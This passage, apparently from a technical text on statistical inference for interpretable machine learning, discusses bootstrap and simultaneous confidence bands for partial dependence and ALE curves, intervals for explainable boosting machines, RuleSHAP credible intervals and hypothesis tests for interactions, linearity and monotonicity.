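| Bootstrap samples of one dataset | Yes | 86–98% |
| Subsamples of one dataset | No | 33–51% |
| Subsamples of one dataset | Yes | 80–95% |

With one dataset, which is all most researchers have, uncorrected intervals missed the true value about half the time or more. The correction raised coverage greatly, but not always to 95%. Coverage also fell as the number of refits grew towards 30.

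These figures are for the average curve the learning procedure would produce, not the true curve. One of the simulated effects was curved, so a linear model could not follow it. The linear model's intervals still had 95% coverage with new data because they contained the average fitted line, so retraining the model does not reveal this kind of bias, however many times it is done.

Leaving out Monte Carlo error can be just as harmful. Some models, such as Gaussian processes, estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions, and a researcher can use that estimate to calculate an interval without retraining. In a second simulation, intervals of this type covered the true curve 66–71% of the time for Gaussian processes and only 34–35% for a correctly specified linear model. Corrected refitting reached 95–97%. For a linear model, however, Monte Carlo error only moves the whole line up or down,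 so a researcher interested in the slope can ignore it.

Missing data add another source of variation, since the values a researcher fills in are uncertain. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) studies this with the same kind of t-based intervals across refits, for PDPs, permutation importance and Shapley importance.

### Bootstrapping the slope

Cook and colleagues retrain the model on each bootstrap sample and calculate a band for the slope of the PDP as well as for its height. For a linear regression, this gave a standard error of 0.012, close to the usual 0.013.

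The boosted trees' curves were much less certain. On the same data, their standard errors averaged 0.28, 0.51 and 1.45 along the curves for features with true slopes of 1, −2 and 10. Part of the increase arises because the trees don't assume a straight line and must estimate the slope separately in each part of the range. The bootstrap also cannot correct the trees' tendency to make slopes too shallow, because trees trained on resampled data have the same tendency.

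Retraining the model on every bootstrap sample accounts for the search for a shape, because each retraining repeats that search. Cook and colleagues warn that the usual standard errors don't account for the search when a researcher finds a curve with a flexible model and then adds it to a linear regression.

They also bootstrap two curves made from Shapley values. One shows the average Shapley value when every case has the same value of the feature. In a model without interactions, this curve is the PDP shifted to average zero. The other shows the feature's share of all absolute Shapley values, which indicates where along its range the feature most influences the predictions.

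On the house-price data, ALE curves had wider and more jagged bands than PDPs because each part of an ALE curve uses only nearby cases. PDPs get some of their precision from predictions for unlikely combinations of features, so their narrower bands are not necessarily better.

### Twenty intervals are not one band

All of these bands are pointwise. At any one value of the feature, a 95% interval contains the correct height in 95% of samples, but that doesn't mean that the band contains the whole curve in 95% of samples. If a curve had 20 points with independent errors, the chance that all 20 intervals were right would be

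0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

At least one interval would miss the true curve in 64% of samples. Errors at neighboring points are usually similar, which lowers that rate. For a straight line with an uncertain height and slope, pointwise intervals contain the entire line about 85% of the time. A wavier curve can fall outside the intervals in more ways, so they contain all of it less often.

A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with the stated probability. The Bonferroni method makes each of 20 intervals a 99.75% interval, which extends 3.02 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. This works however the errors are related, but the band is often wider than necessary. The bootstrap curves give a narrower band. For each bootstrap curve, the researcher records its largest distance from the average curve, measured in standard errors at each point. If 95% of these distances are below 2.6, the band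 extends 2.6 standard errors on either side. The standard errors still have to include learner variance, or the band will be too narrow everywhere.

The difference between pointwise intervals and simultaneous bands matters to anyone who scans a curve for interesting places. In the school data, socioeconomic status has 97 distinct values, each with its own interval. Between −0.66 and −0.47, the result switches back and forth between "below" and "overlap", sometimes because of a single school. A researcher could use the pointwise interval at −0.64 if they had planned to look only there, but would need a simultaneous band if they picked that value because it stood out.

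### Boosting with a theory

An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per feature, each built from boosted trees that use only that feature. The plotted curves are the model itself, so they require no averaging over cases. The usual software computes their error bars with the bootstrap, but little theory supports those error bars.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, change the training so that a theory applies. Ordinary boosting keeps adding trees, while their version keeps a running average of them. After enough rounds, the height of each curve at a point x settles to a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If w_i is the weight on outcome i and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, a 95% interval is

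height of the curve ± 1.96 × σ × √(Σ w_i²).

If the curve at some point were the average of 50 outcomes, each weight would be 1/50 and the standard error would be σ/√50. In two of the three training methods, averaging also shrinks the curve, by half or more in most settings, so the curve is then scaled back up. The third method avoids this shrinkage.

The interval's width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. The theory assumes that the true relationship is a sum of continuous curves, that the noise has the same variance everywhere, and that the outcomes used to set a tree's predictions did not influence where it splits. The features must also be distinct enough for their curves to be estimated separately.

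In simulations with 1,000 cases and five to 20 features, the new 95% intervals for the model's overall prediction had about 95% coverage, while bootstrap intervals had only 29% to 51%. The comparison may be unfair, however. For both methods, the squared prediction error grows by nearly equal amounts as features are added, and extending the pattern back to zero features leaves an error of about 0.25, as noise in the outcomes would. If noise is the explanation, Fang and colleagues counted how often the intervals contained new outcomes, which intervals for an average are not meant to capture. Subtracting 0.25 from the squared error suggests that the bootstrap intervals would contain the true average in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, still below the intended 95% but by much less.

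They also report good coverage for individual curves in a separate simulation with four features. The same theory predicts how far a second study's curve is likely to be from the first. Both curves contain errors, so an interval for the second must be √2 times as wide, or about 41% wider.

A band of this kind cannot show interactions, because the model has none. Random forests and ordinary boosting predicted better than this model on data about wine, obesity and air quality, and Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions. If a feature had opposite effects depending on another feature, and those effects canceled, its curve would be flat and the band around it might be narrow enough to mislead readers into thinking the feature had no effect.

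### An interval for each person

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, attach uncertainty to individual Shapley values instead of an average curve. Their method, RuleSHAP, works as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression and keep the residuals, the part of the outcome that straight lines don't explain.
2. Train a random forest on the residuals, and use its predictions to generate artificial outcomes with added noise.
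3. Train a second forest on the artificial outcomes and turn its branches into yes-or-no rules, such as "over 52 and female".
4. Fit a Bayesian regression to the real outcomes, with both straight-line terms and rules. Its prior assumptions pull most coefficients towards zero.
5. Calculate each person's Shapley values many times, using different plausible sets of coefficients, and take the middle 95% as a credible interval.

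A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right. The artificial outcomes are meant to reduce overconfidence, because rules chosen for fitting the real outcomes would look better than they are when the regression tested them on the same outcomes.

The researchers applied RuleSHAP to 10,000 people from a health study in the Netherlands, adding four columns of noise as a check. None of the noise columns had a significant Shapley value for anyone. The effect of age on cholesterol differed between men and women, especially above age 52, and its effect on blood pressure differed between ethnic groups.

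In 100 simulated datasets at each of three sizes, RuleSHAP flagged noise features less often and real features more often than two other Bayesian methods. In small samples, however, it recovered straight-line effects well but missed a U-shaped one, because only rules can capture a U and there was too little data to establish them. Spadaccini and colleagues leave a thorough study of coverage to future work. Their intervals are pointwise, so among thousands of people, some will probably show a significant effect by chance.

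### Testing the shape

Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, test whether two features interact by using a forest's predictions on a grid. Suppose a forest predicts these blood pressures:

| | Low salt | High salt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 120 | 122 | 121 |
| Old | 130 | 140 | 135 |
| Average | 125 | 131 | 128 |

If the effects of age and salt were additive, each prediction would equal its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For old people with high salt intake, that is 135 + 131 − 128 = 138. The actual prediction is 140, so the deviation is 2. If its standard error is 0.8, the z-statistic is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.012.

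On a larger grid, the test combines all the deviations into a chi-squared statistic, as in Mentch and Hooker's test of a feature's importance. The deviations in each row and column sum to zero, so the 25 deviations on a five-by-five grid have (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom. With a third dimension for the remaining features, the test can check whether two features interact with each other while allowing both to interact with the rest. The interaction test needs only one forest, whereas the importance test needs two.

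As in the importance test, the trees must train on small subsamples. The forest also needs many trees, because with too few the covariance estimate is too large and the test loses power. For large grids, Mentch and Hooker replace the deviations with a smaller number of random combinations of them. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) notes that some tests of this kind could work for other models whose predictions have a known large-sample distribution.

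Correlated features are a problem here too. A full grid includes combinations that rarely or never occur, and extrapolating to them can create an interaction in the forest that doesn't exist in the population. A rejection is more convincing if the grid covers only the region where the two features occur together in the data.

The same approach can test whether a curve is a straight line. At three equally spaced points, the heights of a straight line satisfy

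first height − 2 × middle height + last height = 0,

so a researcher can divide this quantity by its standard error. A simultaneous band gives a cruder test for any shape. If no straight line fits inside a 95% band, the researcher can reject linearity at the 5% level.

Okoli describes the effect of socioeconomic status on mathematics scores as nonlinear, but the intervals around the ALE curve don't rule out a straight line. The line 12.4 + 2.6 × status passes through all 20 intervals that Okoli prints for this curve, and a simultaneous band would be even wider. A more powerful test might rule out a straight line, but the bend in the curve is weak evidence by itself.

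Monotonicity can be the null hypothesis or the conclusion. If it is the null, the researcher checks whether some curve that never falls fits inside the band. The curve for socioeconomic status drops from 15.4 to 14.6 at the top, but that drop depends on a single school, and the straight line described above never falls. The printed intervals are therefore consistent with a steady rise.

Showing that a curve rises everywhere is much harder. Messner's test can't show this, because its null hypothesis is only that there is no trend. A valid approach is to test every step between neighboring points and claim a rise only if each one is significantly positive. Each test can use the ordinary 5% level, because one step that fails its test is enough to block the claim. But this approach can have very low power. With 19 steps, an 80% chance of detecting each one and independent errors, the chance of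 detecting them all is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. Testing a few wide steps would give a much better chance, but could miss a reversal inside one of them.
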